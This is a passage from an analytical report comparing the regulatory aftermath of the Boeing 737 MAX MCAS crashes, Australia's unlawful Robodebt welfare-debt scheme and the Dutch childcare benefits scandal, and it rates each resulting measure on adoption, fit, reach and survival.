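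### Lion Air: a warning that led to a reminder

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, to Jakarta, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but didn't mention the stabilizer or that the crew had switched off its power.

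The aircraft took off again the next morning with the same sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

About a week later the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to deal with a runaway stabilizer but did not mention MCAS. Most pilots learned of the system a few days later, from a Boeing message to airlines and from the press. The FAA had already concluded that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS, and in late November Boeing officials told American Airlines pilots that the fix might take "six weeks-ish".

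On December 3 the FAA's engineers estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged, and the agency let the MAX keep flying. Even with the directive in force, the engineers expected more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet, which they assumed would be 4,800 aircraft flying for about 30 years.

Looking at the risk over months rather than decades makes the decision easier to understand. Fewer than 400 of those 4,800 aircraft were in service, and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. If the predicted crashes are spread evenly over aircraft and years, the chance of one before July was roughly 2%. Regulators could argue that this risk was tolerable for a short time because grounding the whole fleet would be disruptive.

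But the estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. If half the crews failed, the same arithmetic gives about one crash before July. Of the two crews that had already faced the fault, one had crashed and a third pilot had rescued the other.

The House committee never learned which senior officials had seen the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, said he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019 Bahrami and colleagues told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". In a draft review that month, an FAA office found no breach of the rules in how MCAS had been certified. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes.

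On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had again given false readings, and MCAS had activated four times. The crew cut power to the stabilizer, as the directive advised, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer back by hand. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

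China grounded the MAX the next day, and much of the world followed. On the evening of March 12 the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", but it grounded the MAX on March 13, after every other major authority had done so.

The Lion Air crash therefore failed as a warning shot. Regulators issued a binding order within days, but it was addressed to pilots and did not require changes to the software. The crash happened far from the United States and involved an airline with a poor safety record, which probably made it easier to see the pilots as the problem. Boeing's promise of a quick fix then made grounding the plane look unnecessary.

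### Who took the blame

There was some basis for blaming the airlines. The European Union banned Lion Air from its airspace from 2007 to 2016, and a Lion Air mechanic's supposed photographs of the sensor repair showed a different aircraft. American accident investigators later argued that Ethiopia's final report did not adequately cover how the crew flew. But each captain had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, and Boeing had never told the Lion Air pilots that MCAS existed.

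Boeing had designed the system with the pilots as its safeguard. At the November meeting, one of its officials rejected the claim that a single failure could bring the aircraft down, because "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". This comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the safety analysis relied on the pilots as a buffer. Unlike the people in many of Elish's cases, pilots had unions, lawyers and the attention of Congress. Chesley Sullenberger, who had landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, testified that manufacturers should not build aircraft with "inadvertent traps" and leave pilots to cope with them.

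Federal prosecutors focused on two of Boeing's technical pilots, who they said had misled the FAA about MCAS. They charged only one of them, Forkner, in October 2021. His lawyers argued that Boeing and the FAA were using him as a scapegoat, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. No individual has been convicted over the crashes.

The House committee blamed Boeing's culture and the FAA's oversight. Managers of the MAX programme had kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing had cut thousands of hours of planned testing to save money. Republicans on the committee called its report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

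The main dispute about the FAA concerned delegation. The agency has never had enough staff to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some manufacturers' employees to carry out checks on its behalf. Since 2009 it has done this through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a company runs a unit of these employees. Boeing pays its unit members, but they are supposed to represent the FAA. By November 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing's unit 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the employees who replied said they perceived "undue pressure".

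One argument for delegation is that manufacturers' engineers usually know their own systems better than government inspectors could. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the approach was sound, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. But Boeing and the FAA had both reviewed the certification of MCAS and found no violation. The House committee reasoned that the rules themselves needed changing if an aircraft that met them could crash twice in five months.

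### The 2020 act

Before the crashes, Congress had been pushing the FAA to delegate more. On October 5, 2018, just over three weeks before the Lion Air crash, a new law required the agency to "delegate fully" the functions it had agreed to hand over to a company. Congress removed those words in 2020, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act removed them. It became law on December 27, 2020, as part of a year-end spending package. The House had passed its own version by voice vote, despite the dispute over the committee's report. Several of the Act's provisions respond directly to what went wrong with MCAS.

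Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can act on the flight controls or change the flight path without a pilot's command, and how it might fail. Manuals must describe these systems and explain what to do when they malfunction. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings that depend on those assumptions. If these duties had existed in 2016, Boeing could hardly have kept MCAS out of the manual, and the FAA would have had to approve the four-second assumption.

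Under the act, the FAA has had to approve each new unit member individually since January 2022, a duty now in the U.S. Code. The act also provides for FAA advisers to keep in touch with unit members during certification, as AVweb reported in *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. Supervisors who pressure unit members face civil penalties, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*.

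The act also requires manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* describes as formal, organisation-wide procedures for managing risk. A company is meant to look for hazards before they cause accidents. The requirement needed a detailed FAA rule, which the agency published in April 2024. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply, more than eight years after the Ethiopian crash.

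In November 2020 the FAA used powers it already had to order fixes to MCAS on every MAX before the aircraft could fly again. MCAS now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and it can't move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots also have to train in a simulator, which Boeing had spent years trying to avoid.

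### The deadline that Congress moved

One provision of the act, on cockpit alerting systems, lasted only two years. Most modern airliners have a central system that displays faults and helps the crew decide which to deal with first. The 737 is Boeing's only airliner line without one, and the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive. In both crashes the pilots had to make sense of several alarms at once.

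The act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without such a system after December 27, 2022. Boeing had expected to have its two remaining versions, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, certified by then, but it did not, and it warned that it might cancel the MAX 10. In the last days of December 2022, Congress exempted both versions, again through a year-end spending law.

Boeing argued that pilots who switch between versions of the 737 are safer if the cockpits are alike. Relatives of the victims replied that Congress was rewarding the company for missing a deadline it had known about for two years. Both had a point, and the compromise was better than a simple exemption because it requires Boeing to give every MAX a further, computed measure of the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall warnings. That includes the hundreds of aircraft already flying, which the original deadline would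 not have helped. Even so, the episode showed that Congress would set aside a fixed deadline once enforcing it threatened a major product.

### Whether the new oversight held

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier.

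The blowout was a manufacturing failure, while the 2020 act was mostly about approving designs. It is therefore little evidence of whether the rules on hidden software work, but it does count against the broader hope that the act would change how Boeing and the FAA managed safety.

An expert panel created by the act reported the following month that Boeing had made retaliation against unit members less likely, but that managers could still use pay and furlough rankings against them.

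In *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General judged the FAA's methods ineffective. The FAA had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, against a required minimum of 54, but the same kinds of problem kept returning. Inspectors largely chose what to look at and seldom visited outside the weekday first shift, although some work happened only at other times. They also had no reliable record of which of the more than 6,800 final assembly processes for the 737 and 787 they had already checked.

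The inspector general also found that FAA managers had started the process of giving Boeing's unit more functions without knowing about open investigations into pressure on the unit's members. The agency had no criteria for deciding when to return the powers it had taken away.

Those powers covered issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA stopped Boeing issuing them for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. From that September, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 the agency let Boeing issue them for all MAX and 787 aircraft.

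The FAA (2026) gave two reasons for handing over the final check: Boeing's staff and the agency's had made comparable findings about production quality during eight months of alternating, and the change would free FAA inspectors to look for problems earlier in production, where they could do more good. Over the same period, the agency raised its post-blowout limit on MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 47, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

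The second reason is plausible because the FAA is short of inspectors. Behm (2026) told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that a third of the inspector posts in the office overseeing United Airlines were vacant. A final inspection is also a poor way to find missing bolts behind a cabin wall.

The first reason is weaker because Boeing's employees knew that the FAA was comparing their findings with its own, and the trial could not show how they would behave under schedule pressure after it ended. The announcement also gives no figures and no standard that Boeing had to meet, so it doesn't resolve the inspector general's complaint about criteria.

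The return of Boeing's right to sign off individual aircraft is less of a reversal than it may appear, because the MAX crashed as a result of how Boeing and the FAA had approved its design. The FAA never entirely stopped delegating design work, and the 2020 act's limits on that delegation remain. Congress extended several of the act's provisions in 2024 and added yearly ethics training for unit members, according to Baker, Mcintosh and Heibeck in *Testimony Of FAA Before The U.S. House Of Representatives*.

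### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge if Boeing met its terms. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. Prosecutors had not consulted the victims' families, and had told one of their representatives that no criminal investigation was under way.

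The door plug blew out two days before the three-year agreement was due to end. In May 2024 prosecutors declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. The Department of Justice's official chronology, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, records that Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but that the judge rejected the deal in December, partly because of its terms for choosing an outside monitor.

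In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors agreed not to prosecute Boeing. In return, the company accepted a package worth $1.1 billion, under which it could choose a consultant in place of the monitor. The judge doubted that the agreement served the public interest, but he dismissed the charge that November because he concluded that the law gave him little room to refuse.

Some of the families appealed and lost on March 31 in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The judges held that the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended it. They found that prosecutors had met their duty to confer with the families by holding a video call before the new deal. They also ruled that the victims' rights law gave them no power to review whether the dismissal was right. Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

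The court wrote that pilots' unfamiliarity with changes to MCAS had caused the crashes. This account is narrower than the House committee's, but it fits the fraud charge, which concerned what Boeing's employees had told the FAA. Because of that focus, no court had to decide whether a responsible company would have relied on one sensor.

### The four tests

| Measure | Adoption | Fit | Reach | Survival |
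|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency directive after Lion Air | Yes, in about a week | Poor; aimed at pilots | The 737 MAX | No; replaced after the second crash |
| Redesign of MCAS and simulator training | Yes, 20 months after the second crash | Good | The 737 MAX | Yes |
| Disclosure of automatic systems and checks on assumptions about pilots | Yes, in the 2020 act | Good | All new airliner designs | Yes |
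| Limits on delegation and on pressure | Yes, in the 2020 act | Good on paper | All manufacturers with delegated powers | In force; enforcement was weak in 2024 |
| Deadline for cockpit alerting | Yes, in the 2020 act | Good | New airliners | Relaxed after two years |
| Safety management systems | Yes, by a 2024 rule | Partial; very general | Airliner manufacturers and others | Too early to judge |

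The 2020 act has a broader reach than any American measure that followed the flash crash. Congress applied the disclosure duty to every manufacturer and to any system that acts without a pilot's command, whatever its purpose, when it could have dealt with MCAS or Boeing alone. This was easier in aviation than it would be elsewhere because airliners already needed the FAA's approval to fly before the crashes. Congress only had to change what manufacturers must show the FAA.

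The Lion Air crash alone probably would not have produced the act. The House committee opened its investigation only after the Ethiopian crash. If Boeing had delivered its software fix in January 2019, as it had predicted, the faulty system would have been gone, and the instruction to "delegate fully" might still be law.

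## Robodebt: compensation and a royal commission, with general rules slow to follow

Private firms built the systems involved in the flash crash and the MAX crashes, but Robodebt was the Australian government's own, so the government had to make rules for its own departments. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used software to claim welfare debts from about 433,000 people by an unlawful method, despite objections from its own lawyers and a tribunal. It has since refunded the money, agreed to two rounds of compensation and held a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. In July 2023 the commission recommended a general legal framework for automated decisions. The government accepted the recommendation but was still consulting on it in September 2026.

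### How averaging created debts

Australia pays its main benefits for students and the unemployed every fortnight, and recipients who work must report their income for each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments agency Centrelink, had compared those reports with yearly income figures from the tax office. A mismatch could mean that someone had under-reported their income. Staff chose which cases to pursue and could ask employers for payslips.

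Under the new scheme, software took the income in a person's tax record and spread it evenly over the fortnights it covered, a method called income averaging. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported, the department asked for an explanation, sometimes about a job that had ended years earlier. If the person didn't provide enough information, the department calculated a debt from the average. It collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, as Justice Jonathan Beach recounts in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

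Suppose a student earns A$1,500 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$19,500 in all. The student then stops work, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports earning nothing in them. The software divides A$19,500 by 26 fortnights and gets A$750, so the student seems to have hidden A$750 of income in every fortnight on benefits. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (the real income tests were more complicated). The student then appears to have been overpaid by A$300 a fortnight, or A$3,900 in total, but actually owes nothing.

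Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but the wrong one for many students, casual workers and people who lose a job partway through the year. These are the people most likely to need benefits for only some of the year.

Robodebt was unlawful because Australian law bases each payment on what a person actually earned or received in that fortnight, which a yearly average can't establish. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, explains that the scheme also shifted the burden of proof. The government should have had to show that a debt existed, but recipients had to show that it didn't, which often required payslips they no longer had.

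According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.763 billion. It recovered about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 people. Some of them had been overpaid and still owed money after staff recalculated their debts properly.

### Five years of warnings

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme existed, when the Department of Human Services raised the idea with the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. Lawyers there advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong.

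In February 2015 a briefing told the two ministers concerned, Marise Payne and Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison signed the briefing and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes. By March 3 the draft proposal for cabinet said the plan needed no legislation. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the department would assess income as before. Cabinet approved a package of measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

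Complaints and press coverage grew once the letters went out in large numbers. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry and asked the departments whether the scheme was legal. Some officials stalled and withheld documents, including advice that doubted the scheme's legal basis, according to InnovationAus' *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat*. The Ombudsman's published findings did not challenge the scheme's legality, and the government later cited them in its defence.

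The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, rejected averaging as proof of a debt in many cases. But its first-level rulings on welfare settled only the case at hand, and the tribunal did not publish them. The department did not appeal these losses, so no higher body ruled on the method. Most people with the same kind of debt never learned that others had won.

In 2018 an outside law firm also advised the Department of Social Services that averaging alone could not support a debt. Officials left the advice in draft and the scheme continued for another year.

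Government lawyers pointed out Robodebt's weakness in writing in 2014, but the public learned of it only when a royal commission used its legal powers to obtain the documents. This history does not fit well with Lupo's explanation that accidents lead to rules because they expose weaknesses nobody could see.

### The Amato case and two settlements

The scheme ended because of a lawsuit over one debt. Deanna Amato found that the government had taken her tax refund to pay a debt calculated from her averaged income, and Victoria Legal Aid brought her case to the Federal Court. The government conceded in November 2019, which avoided a trial about what its officials had known. It accepted that the debt was invalid because averaged income was not enough to show that she owed it, and the court made orders that both sides had agreed to. The same reasoning applied to hundreds of thousands of other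 debts, and that month the government stopped raising debts from averages alone.

The law firm Gordon Legal started a class action on November 19, 2019. In 2020 the government cancelled all debts based on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised, according to an overview by the financial regulator APRA (2024). The government settled the class action for A$112 million in June 2021. The settlement was in effect interest on the money the government had taken, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. It comes to less than A$300 for each person who had paid.

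Murphy (2021), the judge who approved that settlement, condemned the scheme in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* but thought a blunder more likely than deliberate wrongdoing. He had not seen many of the important documents, thousands of which the royal commission later made public. In September 2024, two members of the class action asked to appeal against the settlement. They argued that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. If proved, this could amount to misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that is hard to establish because it depends on what an official knew.

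The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025, before any court had decided that question. Beach approved it on June 23, 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the first. Compensation accounts for A$475 million of this amount, and the rest is for legal and administrative costs.

People who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving loss, or make an individual claim for more. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. Beach noted many documented cases of such deaths. The last individual payments should arrive by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

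The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That matches the sum of the two settlements (about A$660 million) and all the unlawful debts. If it was calculated that way, it overstates the loss, because the government had no right to those debts and had collected less than half of them. Even without counting the debts, the scheme lost a good deal of money, although it was meant to save it.

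### Recipients, then the robot, then named officials

Ministers had presented the scheme as an attack on cheating. In January 2015 Morrison said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The package that contained Robodebt also assigned federal police officers to work on welfare fraud. The royal commission later found that Alan Tudge, the minister in charge of Centrelink in 2017, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Blame fell first on the people the scheme had wronged, unlike in Elish's cases, where people were blamed because they were closest to the machine's controls.

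Robodebt's software made the calculation that officials had asked for, and a clerk who followed the same instructions would have produced debts that were just as unlawful. Automation made the harm larger, because staff checking cases by hand could never have produced so many debts, and the royal commission considered the removal of people from the process a key factor. The nickname "Robodebt" led critics to blame the software itself and suggested more staff as the remedy. When the government replied to the commission, InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023) described the welfare system as "swapping robots for humans".

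Attention moved to individuals after Labor won the May 2022 election. The new government set up the royal commission that August, under the retired judge Catherine Holmes. She found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. In a sealed chapter, she referred people for investigation by several bodies, including the federal police and the new National Anti-Corruption Commission.

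The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of federal officials, investigated 16 people. In September 2024 it reported that 12 of them had broken the official code of conduct, 97 times in all. It named two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, both former heads of the Department of Human Services. Most of the 12 had already left the public service, so the commission could do little to punish them.

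The anti-corruption commission had received the names of six people, but in June 2024 it declined to investigate any of them. It expected no significant new evidence and thought an inquiry "would not add value in the public interest", as quoted in The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (2024). Hundreds of people complained. The commission's inspector found that its commissioner, Paul Brereton, had stayed too closely involved in the decision despite declaring a connection with one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the matter, and in February 2025 the commission announced that it would investigate.

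The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its results on March 11, 2026, and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors because the admissions it had obtained could not be used in a criminal trial and it judged the remaining evidence too weak.

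Centrelink took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account. In Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026), she called the lack of charges "grossly disappointing". As with Boeing, nobody has been convicted. But Australia's inquiries established, by name, who had misled whom, and the reforms the government adopted fastest address such misleading conduct.

### What the commission recommended

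The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Many were about how officials handle legal advice. For example, a department that proposes a new measure to cabinet should say whether the measure needs legislation and attach any legal advice on that question. Two recommendations concerned automated decisions in general.

The royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. It said people should have a clear way to seek review of an automated decision, and departments should explain in plain language on their websites how the process works. Departments should also make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. The commission also recommended that the government consider a body, new or existing, with the power to monitor and audit automated systems for technical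 faults, fairness, bias and ease of use.

The word "consider" gave the government room to delay. In November 2023 it accepted 56 of the recommendations, some only in principle, and set aside money to develop the framework. It did not adopt the last one, which would have made cabinet documents easier to obtain. Green Left's *Labor falls short on Robodebt royal commission measures* (2023) criticised this omission. The criticism has some merit, because secrecy around the cabinet process had helped to hide the missing legislation.

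The reforms aimed at officials moved quickly. The government had fully implemented 28 recommendations by late 2024, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*. In February 2025 Parliament passed an act to guard against the kind of obstruction the Ombudsman met in 2017. It requires department heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to help an Ombudsman's investigation, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. The anti-corruption commission considered the act and the changes to the budget process sufficient, and recommended nothing further.

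### The general law that has not arrived

Progress on regulating automated decisions has been much slower. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), which lists the status of each recommendation, marked the one for an auditing body as accepted but "Ongoing" in November 2024. That month the Attorney-General's Department opened a public consultation on the legal framework, which closed in January 2025. Seven months later, the department was still "considering the development" of a framework, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025).

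In July 2026 the government announced that it would develop a framework to regulate federal agencies' use of automated decision-making (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). It had already accepted a recommendation to develop one in 2023.

On September 7, 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. It would require agencies to assess the risks of automated systems, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable for those decisions. It would also generally stop agencies from automating decisions that call for judgement. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, records no progress since the day it was introduced.

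The government is unlikely to support it. A spokesperson for the attorney-general, quoted by Kate Chaney (2026), said consultations were continuing to make sure the framework was "appropriate, effective, and durable". Caution has some merit, because federal agencies use automation for everything from simple arithmetic to assessing disabled people's needs, and a law that treated all of this alike would either obstruct harmless systems or barely restrain dangerous ones. But the government has had the recommendation for more than three years, and agencies have kept automating since.

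One dispute is over a tool that, since November 2025, has helped classify the needs of older people seeking care. A Senate inquiry heard that people had requested 834 internal reviews of the tool's decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Senate has passed a bill to ensure that human assessors can override the tool, but the lower house has not. *Robodebt encore* (Weisenberger, 2026) covers another dispute, over changes to the national disability scheme that critics said would allow more automation. Parliament passed those changes in August 2026.

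Two smaller measures partly fill the gap. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials preparing legislation that a computer may make an administrative decision under an act only with express authority from Parliament. This guidance covers the drafting of new laws and does not check the systems agencies already run.

From December 10, 2026, agencies and many businesses will also have to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies (Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, *ADM Issues Paper*, 2026). That duty came out of a long review of privacy law. It would have been of little use to Robodebt's victims, most of whom could have guessed that a computer was involved.

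### Unlawful cancellations in the same system

While the government was consulting, another automated part of the welfare system operated unlawfully. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, job seekers get demerits for failures such as missing appointments. Repeated failures can cost them one week's payment, then two weeks', and then lead to cancellation and a four-week wait.

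Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose the penalty if they found no reasonable excuse for a failure. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials had to consider whether cancelling the payment was the right response to that person's circumstances. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse.

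The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counted 964 people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled in this way before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paused such cancellations in July 2024. A related provision led to another 45 automated cancellations after the pause. The department's policy staff had assumed that its lawyers knew how far the process was automated, while the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood what the amendment meant.

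Deloitte consultants reviewed the computer system and could give no assurance about the decisions it produced. ACOSS, the national council of welfare charities, says at least 10,000 people may have faced unlawful or invalid penalties under the framework as a whole.

This is fairly strong evidence that the department had not applied the lesson to its systems. The unlawful cancellations began almost a year after the first Robodebt settlement and continued for a year after the royal commission reported. The department did behave better than its predecessors in one respect, because it told the Ombudsman about the problem itself, although nearly five months after the pause. In 2017, an official had misled the Ombudsman.

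The response to Robodebt delayed one safeguard. The 2022 amendments also required the head of the department to issue a Digital Protections Framework, binding rules on fairness, transparency, bias and privacy in online employment services. Officials had been drafting it through 2022 and 2023. After the royal commission, the department put it off so that it would match the government's planned general framework for automated decisions. The government never issued the general framework, so job seekers had neither. The Ombudsman pointed out that the department could have issued its rules and revised them later.

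In December 2025 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations promised, in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), to put human decision-makers into the process and to compensate people who had lost payments unlawfully. It resumed two kinds of penalty on October 26, 2026, and expects to resume the rest in early 2027. Advocates objected that the department had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decision-making, as Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*. These penalties resumed without the digital protections that Parliament had ordered four years earlier. The department consulted on a draft of the protections in September 2026 but has yet to issue them.

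### The four tests

Compensation, apologies and findings of misconduct do not count as rules, though they matter to the victims. Ending income averaging does not count either, because existing law already required it.

| Measure | Adoption | Fit | Reach | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of legal advice in cabinet proposals | Yes, as internal government rules | Good | All new spending proposals | Too early to judge |
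| Duty to assist the Ombudsman | Yes, in a 2025 act | Good | All federal departments and agencies | Too early to judge |
| Legal framework for automated decisions | No; still in consultation in September 2026 | Would have been partial | None yet | None |
| Body to audit automated systems | No | Would have been good | None yet | None |
| Disclosure in privacy policies | Only partly because of Robodebt; starts in December 2026 | Poor | Federal agencies and many businesses | Too early to judge |

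How well the missing framework fits the problem is harder to judge than its supporters suggest. Chaney's bill would prohibit unlawful automation, but averaging was already unlawful, and officials kept it going by hiding legal advice. The two reforms the government did adopt make such advice harder to hide. They apply whether or not a computer is involved, and they depend on someone first suspecting a problem.

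An auditing body could check a system before anyone suspected a problem. In 2015 it could have compared Robodebt's formula with the Social Security Act and found the mismatch without seeing any of the withheld advice. The same check in 2022 would have shown that the Targeted Compliance Framework no longer matched the law. Nobody seems to have been hiding anything in that case, but the departments failed to notice that the law had changed.

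## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a fallen government and new algorithm oversight

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay whole years of childcare benefits over small mistakes or none at all, and it treated many of them as fraudsters. The cabinet resigned over this in January 2021. None of the other cases, including Robodebt, brought down a government. Parliament had changed the benefits law before the resignation, and that change has lasted. Dutch measures on algorithms came later and are mostly voluntary. The European Union's binding rules for systems like the one in this scandal will not apply until December 2027.

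### The fraud scandal that came first

In the spring of 2013, two Dutch television programmes reported that a criminal group was bringing people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to collect benefits. The group registered them at a Dutch address, opened bank accounts for them and claimed benefits in their names. The Bulgarians received a little cash and a ride home. The scheme worked because the Netherlands pays these benefits as advances, within about eight weeks of a claim, and does most of its checking afterwards.

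The "Bulgarian fraud" was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, since the public and politicians learned of it at the same time. Parliament debated it on May 14. According to the lower house's record of that debate, the Tweede Kamer's *Feitenrelaas fraude met toeslagen* (2013), opposition member Pieter Omtzigt asked whether the fraud was an isolated incident and whether anyone had known about it earlier. Omtzigt later did as much as any politician to expose what the tax authority was doing to innocent parents.

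That same year the tax authority set up a team to fight organised benefit fraud and started using a computer model to pick out risky claims. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), in its July 2020 report *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, dates the turn towards fighting fraud to 2011 and says the Bulgarian affair strengthened it. So the crackdown began before the affair, and the rule that did most of the financial damage was older still, but the affair gave the crackdown political force. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", House of Representatives, 2024) that members of parliament and journalists had played a driving role in the push for tough policy.

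The Bulgarian fraud prompted a fast and forceful response to the problem as the public then saw it, and that response helped cause a much larger disaster. This makes it harder to hope that warning shots lead to better regulation.

### The repayment rule and the courts

The debts were so large because of a repayment rule that did not depend on an algorithm. Parents had to show that they had paid all their childcare costs, including the share the benefit did not cover. If they could not account for part of the costs, the benefits office (a branch of the tax authority) took back the entire year's benefit.

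Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, and a family receives €10,000 of that in benefit but can prove payments of only €11,500. In proportion to the proven costs, the family is entitled to about €9,583 and should repay about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it owes the full €10,000. After several years, a family could owe more than it earned. *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (Van Nispen, 2024) quotes Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother who received a demand for €125,000.

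The benefits act of 2005 did not spell this rule out, but the benefits office read the law that way, and the Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the Dutch government, accepted its reading for years. The courts could have stopped many of the debts, but parents who appealed generally lost. In October 2019 the Council changed course and allowed benefits to be set in proportion to proven costs. It later conceded in its own review that it should have done so sooner.

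The office also labelled some parents who already owed money as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often wrongly. It refused these parents a personal repayment plan, so they had to find the money at once.

### Hunting fraud in groups

The new anti-fraud team looked for people who organised fraud, usually among childcare agencies. When it suspected an agency, the benefits office could stop payments to that agency's clients without first assessing each family's claim. In the best-known case, involving an agency in Eindhoven, about 300 families lost their benefit. The National Ombudsman examined that case in 2017 and found the approach disproportionately harsh.

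Officials used nationality in these fraud hunts. In July 2013 an official ordered a monthly count of claims by nationality, to spot sudden rises. Twice in 2014, staff who suspected fraud retrieved data on every applicant of one nationality, Ghanaian in one case and Bulgarian in the other. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged all of this unnecessary and discriminatory. It is not known how often the monthly counts ran, because the employee responsible had deleted the searches, citing privacy law.

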